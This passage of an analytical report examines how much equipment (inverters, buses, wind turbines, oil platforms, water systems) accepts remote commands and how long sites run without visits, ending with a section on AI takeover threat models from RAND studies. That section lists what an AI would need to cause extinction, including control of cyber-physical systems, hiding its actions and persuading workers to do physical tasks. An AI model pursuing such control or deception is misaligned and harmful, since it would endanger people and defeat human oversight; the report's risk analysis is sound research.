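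Deye's explanation doesn't settle whether this was remote actuation. If the inverter checks with a server and stops when authorization is denied, whoever controls the server can stop the inverter. If the check happens entirely inside the device, the shutdown is automatic, like a thermostat switching off. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that affected owners' inverters would keep working only if they were offline, which suggests that the connection mattered. But BornCity is a blog, and its account conflicts with Deye's statement that no other regions were affected.

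A software update provides clearer evidence of what Deye can do. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that the company sent an automatic update to small inverters, after which some no longer fed electricity into the grid. The problem seemed to affect mainly owners who had not connected an external relay, a safety switch that Deye had supplied to meet German rules. Deye may not have meant the update as a stop command, but it did change the inverters' software remotely. It is not known how many inverters stopped in either case.

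### The harvesters taken from Melitopol

In 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. There they couldn't start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely, according to Fylyppov and Lister in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Their source for this was one unnamed contact in Melitopol.

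If the account is right, someone could remotely prevent a harvester from starting. The account doesn't show that anyone could stop a harvester in the middle of a field or start one remotely. It also doesn't show that all 27 machines were locked, since the contact mentioned only the harvesters.

The account also does not establish who sent the command. Farm Equipment (2022), an American trade magazine, credits the dealership rather than Deere. A dealer can have this access only if the machine or the maker's system allows it, so the case is evidence that someone in the sales chain had access, though not necessarily Deere's headquarters. The lock may not have been permanent, because the contact thought the thieves had found people in Russia who were trying to bypass it.

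### The bus test in Oslo

Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain in 2025 to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reports that the VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air. The Yutong bus could, and its maker could use a mobile connection to access the system that managed the bus's battery and power supply.

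Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Fortune (2025) went further, reporting that the test showed the maker could turn the buses off remotely. But Ruter describes only a connection that might allow a stop. It does not report that Yutong sent a stop command and the bus stopped, so this is weaker evidence than the German solar test.

Yutong denies that it could do so. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that its communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, motor or brakes, and that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and only for functions such as comfort and diagnostics. The two accounts could be partly compatible, because a fault in the power supply might immobilise a bus without any command reaching the motor. But they conflict on updates if an update can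 change how the bus manages its battery.

Neither company suggests that Yutong can drive the buses remotely, so the dispute affects only the stop share. The same question applies to makers outside China. Sustainable Bus points out that other new models, including one from Mercedes, receive updates over the air.

Ruter can limit Yutong's access without giving up the connection. The bus has only one link to the outside, so Ruter can easily disconnect the bus. Ruter is also adding equipment that delays incoming signals, so its staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus.

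## What still needs people on site?

Most equipment that accepts remote commands still needs people for repairs, supplies and other physical work. For example, a pump that can be started remotely still needs someone to replace its worn seal. If nobody came, most of this equipment would eventually stop. A machine tool might run out of parts within hours, while the simplest oil platforms might run for as long as two years. Losing the remote link often matters less than losing the people on site, because many machines keep running under local automatic control and people at the site can operate others by hand.

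### Work that commands can't do

| Task | Example | What a remote operator can sometimes do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Looking for leaks and cracks | Check cameras and sensors, where someone has installed them |
| Repair | Replacing a worn bearing | Switch to a spare machine |
| Cleaning | Clearing branches from a water intake | Run a mechanical rake, if the site has one |
| Refuelling and restocking | Filling a diesel tank | Slow the machine down to save fuel |
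| Loading | Clamping a casting in place | Use up parts that are already loaded |
| Tool changes | Fitting a new cutter | Select a spare from the machine's own rack |
| Clearing jams | Pulling a crushed box out of a conveyor | Reverse the conveyor |
| Resetting protection | Resetting a safety device that has tripped | Reset it remotely, if the design allows this |
| Restarting after a fault | Opening hand valves and relighting burners | Start the parts that are undamaged and ready |

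Most of these tasks need people because nobody has built an actuator for them. But resetting a tripped safety device often requires a visit by design. The device has detected something that may be dangerous, so designers want someone to look at the equipment before it runs again.

Unstaffed oil platforms show that the need for people on site is partly a design choice. *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (Nielsen, 2016), a report by the engineering consultancy Ramboll for Norway's petroleum directorate, describes several types that operators can shut down from another platform. If the shutdown starts on the unstaffed platform, someone may have to go there to reset it. On a minimal design meant for very rare visits, operators can instead check the equipment on closed-circuit television and reset it remotely.

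### Running time without a visit

The stop, start and redirect shares describe what commands can do today, but not how long the equipment would keep working. That requires a second measure, the running time without a visit. It is the time a site can keep producing after the last person leaves, while remote operators can still send commands. Whichever limit comes first determines it:

T = the smallest of (supplies ÷ rate of use), (storage space ÷ rate of output) and (time until a fault that needs someone on site)

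A dairy farm's milking robots might run for a week without help, but if the milk tank holds only two days' milk and no tanker comes, the farm's running time is two days.

Faults often limit remote operation of complex plants more than anything else does. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts that all have to work, and each part breaks down and needs repair once every ten years on average. The plant then averages 100 breakdowns a year, or about one every four days. Even if every part accepts remote commands, the plant has about an 85% chance of stopping within a week. Standby equipment helps, but each time an operator switches to a spare pump, the plant has one fewer spare until someone repairs the broken one.

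Sites whose machines work in parallel fail more gradually. A wind farm with one broken turbine still produces most of its electricity, so its running time depends on how much output it must lose before it counts as stopped. Half of normal output is one reasonable threshold.

Combining the two measures gives the share of output that would continue after a given time without visits. Suppose remote operators could produce 60% of an economy's output today, but two-thirds of that 60% comes from sites with running times under a week. After a week without visits, only 20% of the economy's output would continue.

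It is difficult to measure how long equipment can run unattended, because owners usually visit before anything breaks. The time between visits therefore tends to understate how long the equipment could run. Designers' estimates may overstate it, because they may be untested.

### Wind turbines

Data on visits to British offshore wind farms are unusually good. *Performance & Reliability Report 2025* (Yardley, Isaacs and Suryawanshi, 2026) covers 1,947 turbines. In the year to March 2025, technicians made about 67 transfers from vessels per turbine, including some transfers to substations. Each technician is counted separately, so one visit can count as several transfers. Teams of three would mean about 22 visits per turbine, or one every 16 days, while pairs would mean one every 11 days.

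Turbines can run longer than that without a visit. Operators schedule much of their maintenance for summer, when the sea is calmer and stopping a turbine loses less electricity. Transfers average 10.2 per turbine in August but 3.4 in December, which would be about one visit that month by a team of three.

The turbines also had about 63 forced outages each in the year to March 2025. With only 22 visits, about two-thirds of those outages must have ended without a visit, either automatically or after a remote reset. But two years earlier there were only 26 outages per turbine, and availability has barely changed since, so operators may have started recording more minor alarms. At 26 outages a year, 22 visits could have covered almost all of them.

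Technicians replacing a blade or gearbox on an offshore wind turbine usually need a jack-up vessel, which stands on the seabed while its crane lifts the parts. Yardley and colleagues put the rate of such major repairs at 0.09 per turbine per year, or about one every 11 years. Each repair can stop a turbine for weeks.

Failure rates offer another way to estimate how long turbines on land would keep running without repair visits. *Modeling and control of modern wind turbine systems* (2017) uses annual rates of 0.57 failures in the electrical system, 0.43 in the control system and 0.10 in the gearbox, a total of 1.1 per turbine. If failures occur at random and each stops the turbine until someone comes, the fraction still running after t years without a visit is e^(−1.1t). About 91% would still be running after one month, 76% after three months, half after seven and a half months and 33% after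 a year.

This estimate is probably too long. It leaves out failures in other parts, such as the blades and hydraulics, and it assumes that turbines fail no more often without maintenance. Regular maintenance is also part of the reason onshore turbines are out of service for only about seven days a year.

### Oil platforms

Nielsen gives both the time that unstaffed platforms can run alone and the time between visits:

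| Type of platform | Designed running time | Usual time between visits | Maintenance hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, with processing equipment | 1 to 5 weeks | About a day to a week | Not known |
| Simple, with a helicopter deck | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks | 5,000 to 6,000 |
| Simple, without a helicopter deck | 3 to 5 weeks | 3 to 5 weeks | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| Minimal, without a crane | 6 to 24 months | 6 to 24 months | Under 500 |

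How often crews visit a platform depends on convenience as well as need. They visit the complex platforms more often than the designed running time seems to require, partly because rules don't allow some of the older designs to run unattended continuously and partly because helicopters can land there easily. Very small platforms near the American coast also get frequent visits, from twice a week to once every two weeks, partly because boats can reach them easily.

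Designers lengthen the time an offshore platform can run between visits mainly by removing equipment. A power cable from another platform replaces a diesel generator, which needs fuel and often breaks down. Corrosion-resistant metal also reduces the need for painting and inspection. Life rafts and fire extinguishers kept on the platform can add visits because someone has to inspect them, so crews visiting the simplest platforms can bring their own.

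The figures for minimal platforms are partly theoretical, and these platforms don't process the oil. Munin, a processing platform in the Norwegian North Sea, will be a harder test. Aker BP has designed it without a helicopter deck, living quarters or lifeboats, and plans to send people only for scheduled work and house them on a ship alongside. According to Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, production should start in 2027, so Munin has no operating record yet.

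### Trucks, machine tools and data centres

A large driverless diesel haul truck may burn around 200 litres of fuel an hour and carry about 5,000 litres, so it can run for roughly a day before refuelling. Mines commonly service such trucks every 250 to 500 operating hours, which is 12 to 25 days at 20 hours a day. Automatic refuelling could therefore extend the running time from a day to a few weeks.

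The machine tool in the pump factory could run for ten hours without help if loaded with 24 castings. Loading more would let it run longer, but only until the first fault. With a 1% chance of a fault on each casting, the machine has an even chance of needing help by the 69th, after about 29 hours. A bigger rack for castings would therefore roughly triple its running time, but extending it further would require fewer faults.

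Servers can run for two years without anyone on site. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 of them in a steel container and lowered it to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. Nobody could enter the container until the company raised it just over two years later. Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a similar group on land. However, the container received its electricity by cable from the shore, so the experiment didn't test how long the power supply could run without people. Ordinary data centres also have cooling equipment and backup generators that need maintenance.

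### When the remote link fails

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The German turbine maker ENERCON lost much of its ability to monitor and control 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 GW.

During the outage, the turbines kept producing in automatic mode, but ENERCON, their maker, lost remote access to them. If a fault stopped a turbine, ENERCON had to send a service team to reset it. Grid operators could still limit the turbines' output because they used separate links.

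Restoring the connections took weeks and required work at the wind farms. On 22 March, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. ENERCON's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that more than 95% of the turbines had reconnected by 19 April. Service teams had replaced damaged satellite equipment at some sites and installed mobile connections at others. Many of the wind farms had no backup link.

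The failure rates for onshore turbines suggest why production could continue. Most of ENERCON's turbines have no gearbox, which leaves electrical and control failures. These occur about once per turbine each year, or 16 times a day across 5,800 turbines. Without repairs, about 7% of the turbines would have stopped by 22 March.

Minor faults could have required far more visits. At 26 outages per turbine a year, the lower British offshore figure, the fleet would have had more than 400 outages a day. The number that needed a visit depends on how many cleared automatically. The case shows that turbines can run without their maker's link, but ENERCON's statements from February and April don't give the number of visits or the amount of lost output.

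On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at substations connecting at least 30 wind and solar farms to Poland's grid. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national cyber incident team, found that grid companies lost remote control of the sites but electricity generation continued. These substations normally have no staff, and some of the damaged controllers could no longer start properly, so restoring remote control probably required sending people to the sites.

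The farms kept running, but this is limited evidence of resilience because it may have depended partly on what the attackers chose to do. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation as well. Even losing all 30 farms would not have threatened the stability of the Polish grid at the time.

An attack the same month shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at another Polish site, a plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) credits the plant's operators with keeping the outage short, and customers did not lose their heating. If the plant had been unstaffed, someone might have had to travel there before doing the same work.

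### Running water systems by hand

In July 2026 attackers locked American water utilities out of some of their controllers. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes incidents in at least seven states, including flooding and loss of water pressure. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), reported that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period and some told customers to boil their water. But Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports that officials had no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe.

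In Braham, Minnesota, staff noticed a fault at the well that fills the city's water tower. They disconnected the affected controls, loaded a backup and had the plant running again after 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The tower usually holds enough water for two days, so residents never lost their supply. Plymouth, also in Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. It disconnected them from the mobile network and ran the sites manually until it had dealt with the problem.

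Crews can often operate equipment manually because it still has local controls. For example, a local/remote switch beside a Seattle pump lets a crew run the pump when the remote system has failed. The FBI and EPA found that the effects of the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation and on whether the affected controller operated equipment or only monitored it.

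Running many sites by hand takes a lot of people. Suppose a city has 16 sites, as Plymouth does, and must check each one every four hours, with each check taking half an hour including the drive. Each round of checks would take eight hours of work, so two people would have to be on duty at all times. Covering a whole week would take eight or nine full-time workers. A city might manage this for a few days by cancelling other work, but it would have to hire people to keep going for months. It would need fewer people if float switches or other local controls still ran the pumps automatically.

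These cases can't show what share of American water systems could run by hand. CISA later counted more than 100 systems that attackers targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the country's approximately 50,000 community water systems, and the attackers didn't choose their targets as a representative sample.

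### Are manual skills and staffing shrinking?

There is some evidence that fewer people are working at remotely operated sites, but much less evidence on whether the people there could still take over by hand. Technician transfers to British offshore turbines fell from about 11 per turbine a month in 2014–15 to fewer than six in 2024–25, though they have changed little over the past three years. Better planning and more reliable turbines could explain much of that fall, so it doesn't necessarily mean operators have lost the ability to make repairs.

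In 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of water and wastewater plant operators would fall by about 6% between 2023 and 2033, partly because automation makes each operator more productive. The projection doesn't separate operators who can run a plant manually from those who know only its computer system.

Past emergencies suggest that knowing how to run equipment by hand can still matter. A cyberattack on Ukrainian power companies in 2015 cut power to about 225,000 customers, and crews restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing breakers by hand. When a cyberattack hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, the BBC reported that retired workers returned to some plants to help run them manually. That worked because the former employees were still available, which may not be true in another 20 years.

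To test which skills people forget, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' physical control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised it, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next without the automatic systems. Plant operators might similarly remember how to turn each valve but forget the order, though a small study of pilots is only weak evidence about them.

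The FBI and EPA advise American utilities to practise manual operation regularly, and Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, has called for federal money to strengthen manual controls at water plants, according to ASIS International. But no official statistic shows how many plants could run by hand, for how long, or whether the number is falling.

Some of the sites designed to run longest without visits may be the hardest to take over by hand. Staff inside a power station can reach its local controls in minutes. If Munin's remote link failed and the platform needed manual operation, a crew would have to travel there by ship and live on the ship while they ran the platform.

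## Is the share growing?

The share is probably growing, but nobody measures it directly. More firms use connected devices, though many of these devices are security cameras. Self-driving machines are also becoming more common but are still a tiny part of the total. Over the next decade, the trend will probably depend most on how quickly owners replace old equipment and how much of the new equipment accepts remote commands.

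### Surveys of connected devices

In 2021, 29% of EU firms with at least ten employees used internet of things devices, according to Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things in enterprises*. OECD's *Measuring the Internet of Things*, a comparison of national surveys, reports that the European average had risen by close to 8 percentage points in a year. That would be very fast growth, but Eurostat changed its questions between the two surveys, which may explain some of the rise.

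The 8-point difference between Eurostat's 2020 and 2021 results can't serve as a growth rate, because the questions changed. In 2020 Eurostat asked firms about types of device, such as smart meters and tracking sensors. In 2021 it asked what they used the devices for, and one of the options was securing their premises, with smart locks and cameras as examples. Of the firms that used any devices, 72% chose it. In 2020, a firm whose only connected device was a security camera would probably have had to answer "other", and might not have thought of the camera at all. Eurostat also told firms in 2021 to leave out plain sensors that nobody can monitor or control over the internet, which should have lowered the result. The net effect of these changes is unknown.

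A bigger problem is that the surveys don't separate firms that read data from their machines from firms that can command them:

| Survey | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2020 | Devices that "can be monitored or remotely controlled via the Internet" | About 21% of firms |
| Eurostat, 2021 | The same, without plain sensors | 29% of firms |
| Canada, 2019 | Industrial equipment with built-in internet-connected devices | 7% of manufacturers, over 15% of utilities and mining firms |
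| Israel, 2020 | Connected machines and objects that exchange data "and/or affect their operation" | 6% of firms, 18% in energy |

The OECD's definition is closer to remote actuation than the broader wording used in the national surveys. It covers devices "whose state can be altered via the Internet", which would include a valve and exclude a thermometer.

Eurostat's production figures are more relevant than its headline figure. Among EU firms with connected devices, 36% of large firms and 15% of small ones used them in production processes, which is about 17% of all large firms and 4% of all small ones. These figures include firms that only monitor a process, because Eurostat's example was sensors or tags used to "monitor or automate" it. They may also exclude older refineries and power stations, whose managers might not think of a 1990s control system as part of the internet of things.

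The American surveys don't track the share over time either. In the 2018 Annual Business Survey, the Census Bureau asked firms about artificial intelligence, cloud computing, robotics and the digitisation of business information (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020, *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*). The 2019 survey, which collected data from more than 300,000 firms, used a different list: AI, robotics, dedicated equipment, specialised software and cloud computing (Anderson, Beede and colleagues, 2022). The 2023 survey covered nearly the same five (Census Bureau, 2025). A firm could report using all five technologies without owning a machine that can be controlled from off site.

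Eurostat's series won't continue in 2025 or 2026, because the mandatory questions for those years don't include whether a firm uses connected devices (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1883*, 2024; *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310*, 2025). Both sets of questions cover monitoring (whether firms analyse data from sensors) and autonomy (whether they use AI that moves machines by its own decisions, such as autonomous robots and drones).

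### Why a share of firms isn't a share of output

The share of firms that use connected devices can understate the share of output those firms produce, because large firms are more likely to use the devices and also produce more. Suppose large firms are 5% of all firms but make 60% of output. With the European figures for connected devices in production, about 5% of firms would use them, but those firms would make about 12% of output.

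It can also overstate the share, because a firm with one connected machine counts as much as a firm with a thousand. If the firms in this example had connected a tenth of their production on average, the connected machines would handle about 1% of output, and some of those machines would only send readings.

The same two errors affect growth rates. If thousands of small firms each connected one device, the share of firms would jump but the share of output would barely change. If a few large steelmakers connected their mills, the opposite would happen.

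### New machines and relocated operators

Nobody publishes a count of remote operations centres, so their growth rate is unknown. Companies have certainly opened some, including Rio Tinto's in 2010, Air Liquide's in 2017 and Aker BP's onshore control room in 2019. But a new control room doesn't always raise the remote share, and neither does a new autonomous machine:

| Change | Example | Effect on the remote share |
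|---|---|---|
| Remote control replaces someone on site | Rio Tinto's driverless trains | The start share rises |
| Remote control adds to local control | A control device on a rooftop solar plant | The stop share rises |
| The operator moves off site | The Ivar Aasen control room | Rises only if the site couldn't accept off-site commands before |
| A machine runs itself under supervision at the site | Haul trucks supervised from beside the pit | None |

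The share of the physical economy that can be operated remotely may rise years before an operator moves off site, when the company installs a link that can carry commands. Moving the staff then changes who uses the link but doesn't raise the share again.

Autonomous equipment is growing faster than the economy. The number of autonomous haul trucks nearly tripled in two years, Waymo's fleet grew by a third between February and October 2026, and the stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. But the fastest-growing fleets are small. About one in 140,000 of the world's motor vehicles is a robotaxi, so even if the number of robotaxis doubled every year, they would take more than ten years to reach 1%.

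Robots are far more numerous, but they often work alongside people instead of replacing everyone on site. Among American firms that had adopted robotics, 9.5% told the Census Bureau that the technology had increased their number of workers between 2020 and 2022, and 8.1% said it had reduced the number. The difference was not statistically significant, and the most common answer was that the number hadn't changed. This is consistent with robots taking over only some of the tasks.

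### A model of replacement

New equipment is probably easier to operate remotely than old equipment. The American valve rule for pipelines and South Australia's solar rules apply mainly to new equipment, and Aker BP designed Munin without living quarters. Where this is true, the remote share rises as owners replace worn-out machines, even if nobody adds remote control to existing ones.

Suppose 30% of today's equipment is remotely operable, 80% of new equipment is, and owners replace 4% of the stock each year. In the first year, the discarded equipment takes away 1.2 percentage points of remotely operable equipment (30% of 4%), and the new equipment adds 3.2 points (80% of 4%). The share therefore rises by two points, to 32%. Later gains are smaller, because more of the discarded equipment is itself remotely operable. After t years the share is:

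S = n − (n − s)(1 − r)^t

Here s is the starting share (0.3), n is the share of new equipment that is remotely operable (0.8), and r is the fraction of equipment replaced each year (0.04). With these values, the share after ten years is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.96¹⁰, or about 47%, and it can approach 80% but not exceed it.

The average lifetime of the equipment makes a big difference. The last column assumes that owners also retrofit equipment, adding remote control each year to 2% of the machines that still lack it:

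| Average lifetime | Replaced each year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 10 years, with retrofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 63% | 74% | 68% |
| 20 years | 5% | 50% | 62% | 58% |
| 25 years | 4% | 47% | 58% | 56% |
| 30 years | 3.3% | 44% | 55% | 54% |
| 50 years | 2% | 39% | 47% | 50% |

Umbelino writes that industrial control hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years. With those lifetimes, the share would be between 44% and 50% after ten years without retrofits. For equipment that lasts 50 years, ten years of modest retrofitting raises the share more than twenty years of replacement alone. Retrofits are also often cheap. A pump that already has an electric starter may need only a new controller and a modem, while a hand valve also needs a motor.

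The model assumes that owners replace equipment at random, so some machines are replaced twice in ten years while others from the original stock remain. If owners always discard the oldest machines first, they replace 40% of the original stock in ten years and the share reaches 50%. If all of those old machines lack remote control, the share reaches 62%. The share would also rise faster if the total stock grew, reaching about 53% with growth of 2% a year and the same rate of replacement.

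The most important assumption is that 80% of new equipment can be operated remotely, and no official statistic reports the true figure. At 40%, the share would reach only 33% after ten years. At 30%, it wouldn't grow at all. The starting share of 30% is just as hypothetical, so the model shows how fast the share could change but doesn't forecast it.

It also describes equipment, not output. If plants had ten steps in series, each remotely operable independently of the others, raising equipment coverage from 30% to 47% would raise the stop share from 97% to 99.8% but leave the start share below 0.1%. If instead all or none of each plant's steps were remotely operable, both shares would rise from 30% to 47%. Ten years of steady modernisation could therefore greatly change what a remote operator can do, or hardly change it at all.

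### Restrictions on remote access

Lithuania has gone further than most countries in limiting remote control of power plants. Its law restricting remote control of inverters took effect in May 2025 and has applied to existing plants since May 2026, according to the IEA, and some of those plants need new equipment to comply. The law covers solar, wind and storage plants over 100 kW and is aimed at access from countries that Lithuania considers a threat, above all China. Owners and grid operators in Lithuania can still send commands, so the law reduces the share that foreign manufacturers can stop remotely but not necessarily the total share that can be stopped remotely.

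The European Commission has restricted EU funding for solar, wind and storage projects that use inverters from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which it considers high-risk. Of these, only China is a major supplier. The full scope had not been published when the IEA wrote, but the IEA reports that the restrictions are widely expected to apply directly only to large plants that receive EU money. That would exempt most rooftop systems, to which manufacturers have much more access.

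Cost could reinforce this pattern, because avoiding Chinese inverters raises project costs by the smallest percentage in large plants, where makers have the least access. The IEA estimates that choosing an inverter from a company based outside the high-risk countries adds just under 2% to the cost of a large European solar project. For a small system, it adds 3% to 4% with a common string inverter, but around 20% with a hybrid inverter or microinverters.

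Even a complete switch to European inverters wouldn't make solar plants less remotely operable, because the new inverters would also accept remote commands. Some rules change only where inverters send their data. Since 2025, India has required inverters in a subsidised rooftop scheme to send data only to servers in India, but this does not by itself prevent anyone from sending commands through those servers.

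Advice to take controllers off the internet could reduce remote operation more directly. After an attack on a water authority in Pennsylvania in 2023, the US cybersecurity agency told utilities to disconnect their PLCs from the open internet. It said utilities that needed remote access should put a firewall or a virtual private network in front of the controller. Utilities that do this can still operate remotely, so the advice can reduce exposure much more than the remote share.

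### Why flat exposure counts don't show a plateau

Counts of internet-exposed devices were fairly flat in 2025, but remote operation may still be growing. The count depends on both the number of remotely operable devices and the fraction of them that are exposed. If the number of remotely operable devices grew by 8% a year while the exposed fraction fell by about 7%, the count would stay the same.

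Newer equipment can also be harder for scanners to find. Some modern controllers connect outward to a cloud server and send it their readings. They may not answer unsolicited connection attempts, so a scan can miss them, but the server can send commands back through the same connection if the controller accepts them. Umbelino also found that the number of devices on general-purpose protocols that many new controllers support was slowly rising. His main count leaves these devices out.

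National counts can change for unknown reasons. In Lithuania, exposure of a protocol for controlling substations rose by 107% over 2025, the year the country began restricting remote control of inverters. Umbelino recommends investigating the increase but doesn't treat it as settled. The rise could reflect new connections, better scanning or decoys, so it isn't evidence that the inverter law failed.

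### AI systems that change plant settings

Chemical plants have long used software that adjusts setpoints automatically, but companies are now letting systems that learn from data make some of these adjustments. In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several AI agents were directly controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents run the process that removes acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide.

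The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn a high score. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the plant has since used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with less manual intervention. This is good evidence that AI can adjust a working process, but it doesn't show that the AI could start the plant from cold or run it without staff.

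A Chinese company, 深度智控, sells AI control for chip factories, data centres and other energy-intensive sites. Its founder, Li Hui, claimed in an interview in Xinhua's *深度智控* (2026) that tests in a data centre had improved efficiency by 22% to 28% after 17 days of work, against a prediction of at least 21%. The project dates from 2021, so closed-loop control, in which the software acts on its own decisions and measures the results, isn't new. The company has since released standard products for smaller systems and raised money from investors including Aramco.

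Other announcements give less detail about what the AI is allowed to do. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) names Borouge International, a petrochemical company, as the customer. A press release from the Chinese automation company 中控技术 (SUPCON) (2026) describes Jingbo Petrochemical as moving towards AI-driven autonomous operation. Evonik, a German chemical company, reports that AI helps its Oxeno business save energy, which AI could do by advising operators without sending commands.

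Language models can also help at an earlier stage. *little m* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that turns engineers' text and diagrams into mathematical models for controlling a process. The agent did substantially better than general-purpose language models on 50 test scenarios. The tests measured how well it formulated the mathematical models, not whether a plant would run well with them.

General surveys don't show how common AI control is, because a firm that uses a chatbot to write emails counts the same as one that lets AI run a furnace. OECD (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024. Among large firms, the 2025 share was 52%. OECD suggests that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT may have contributed to the increase.

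AI control doesn't necessarily raise the remote share. If the AI runs on a computer inside the plant and nobody off site can command it, it is automatic equipment, like a thermostat. The share rises if the AI runs on a supplier's server and sends setpoints to the plant, or if the supplier can change the AI's targets remotely, because the plant then accepts commands from off site. Neither Yokogawa's announcement nor Cook's article establishes where the Fadhili agents run.

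Official guidance discourages connections that would raise the share. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published jointly, recommends sending data out of the plant for AI to analyse without giving the AI system persistent access to the plant. It also advises owners to ask suppliers whether a product can work on site without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. Some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function.

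The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also say that every process that uses AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and that operators should keep practising the skills they would need to take over. But the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies give no figures on how many plants follow it.

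## What do arguments about AI takeover assume about the share?

Some researchers worry about AI takeover, in which advanced AI systems take control from people or even kill everyone. Whether this could happen depends partly on how much equipment the AI could operate, but the relevant quantity varies between arguments. An AI that turned on people suddenly could use only the machines that already accept remote commands. An AI that had to survive without people would also need a way to do repairs and other work that can't be done through remote commands. If people had spent years building robots for it first, today's share would matter much less.

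### What AI would need to cause extinction

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. They started with the hypothesis that it couldn't, and looked at nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases. Michael Vermeer, one of the three, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The team thought the other two could cause extinction but would be immensely hard to carry out.

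They concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to succeed:

- The objective of causing extinction
- Control of the physical systems that create the threat
- The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing
- The ability to carry on without people

The second and fourth are close to the two measures used here. In the report's list, as The Sociable reproduces it, they are integration with "key cyber-physical systems" (machines that computers control) and survival "without human maintainers".

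Control of key systems corresponds to the remote share only for the equipment a particular plan needs. Vermeer's examples are the means to launch nuclear weapons, which fall outside all the sectors measured here, and chemical manufacturing. A combined share of 40% could include every pumping station and no chemical plants, so it would be little help in assessing either example. The greenhouse gas scenario would also require a few hundred million tonnes of gas. To make that much, an AI would have to start or redirect chemical plants and keep them running, and the start share for large chemical plants is probably near zero.

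Survival without human maintainers corresponds to how long a plant can run without a visit. RAND included it because the AI would still have work to do after society began to collapse. If that work took a year, a plant that could run alone for only a month would not be enough unless robots could repair it. The AI's own data centres and power supply would also have to keep running.

An AI could partly make up for a low share by persuading people to do physical tasks for it, as long as they kept cooperating. For example, it wouldn't need a valve it could operate remotely if it could talk a worker into turning it.

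RAND has also run four sessions in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the scenario, the AI already controlled robots, drones, and some of the systems that run water and power supplies. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. Participants wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, as well as backup systems for critical infrastructure. Because the designers chose how far the agents had spread, the sessions show how officials might react to a high share, not that the share is high.

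### Counting robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary that uses AI. Its main concern is future robots controlled by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. If many robots shared a security flaw, an attacker could send them all malicious instructions, and the robots could use their own intelligence to carry out those instructions.

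To show the scale of the problem, they compare the number of robots in the world with the size of the US federal workforce. Their robot total adds mobile robots, autonomous vehicle sales and drone sales, regardless of what each machine can do. They acknowledge elsewhere that these differences in capability matter, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner could do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

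Most new robots are much closer to the Roomba. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate production by type for Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 66% |
| Drones | 16 million | 32% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 1% |
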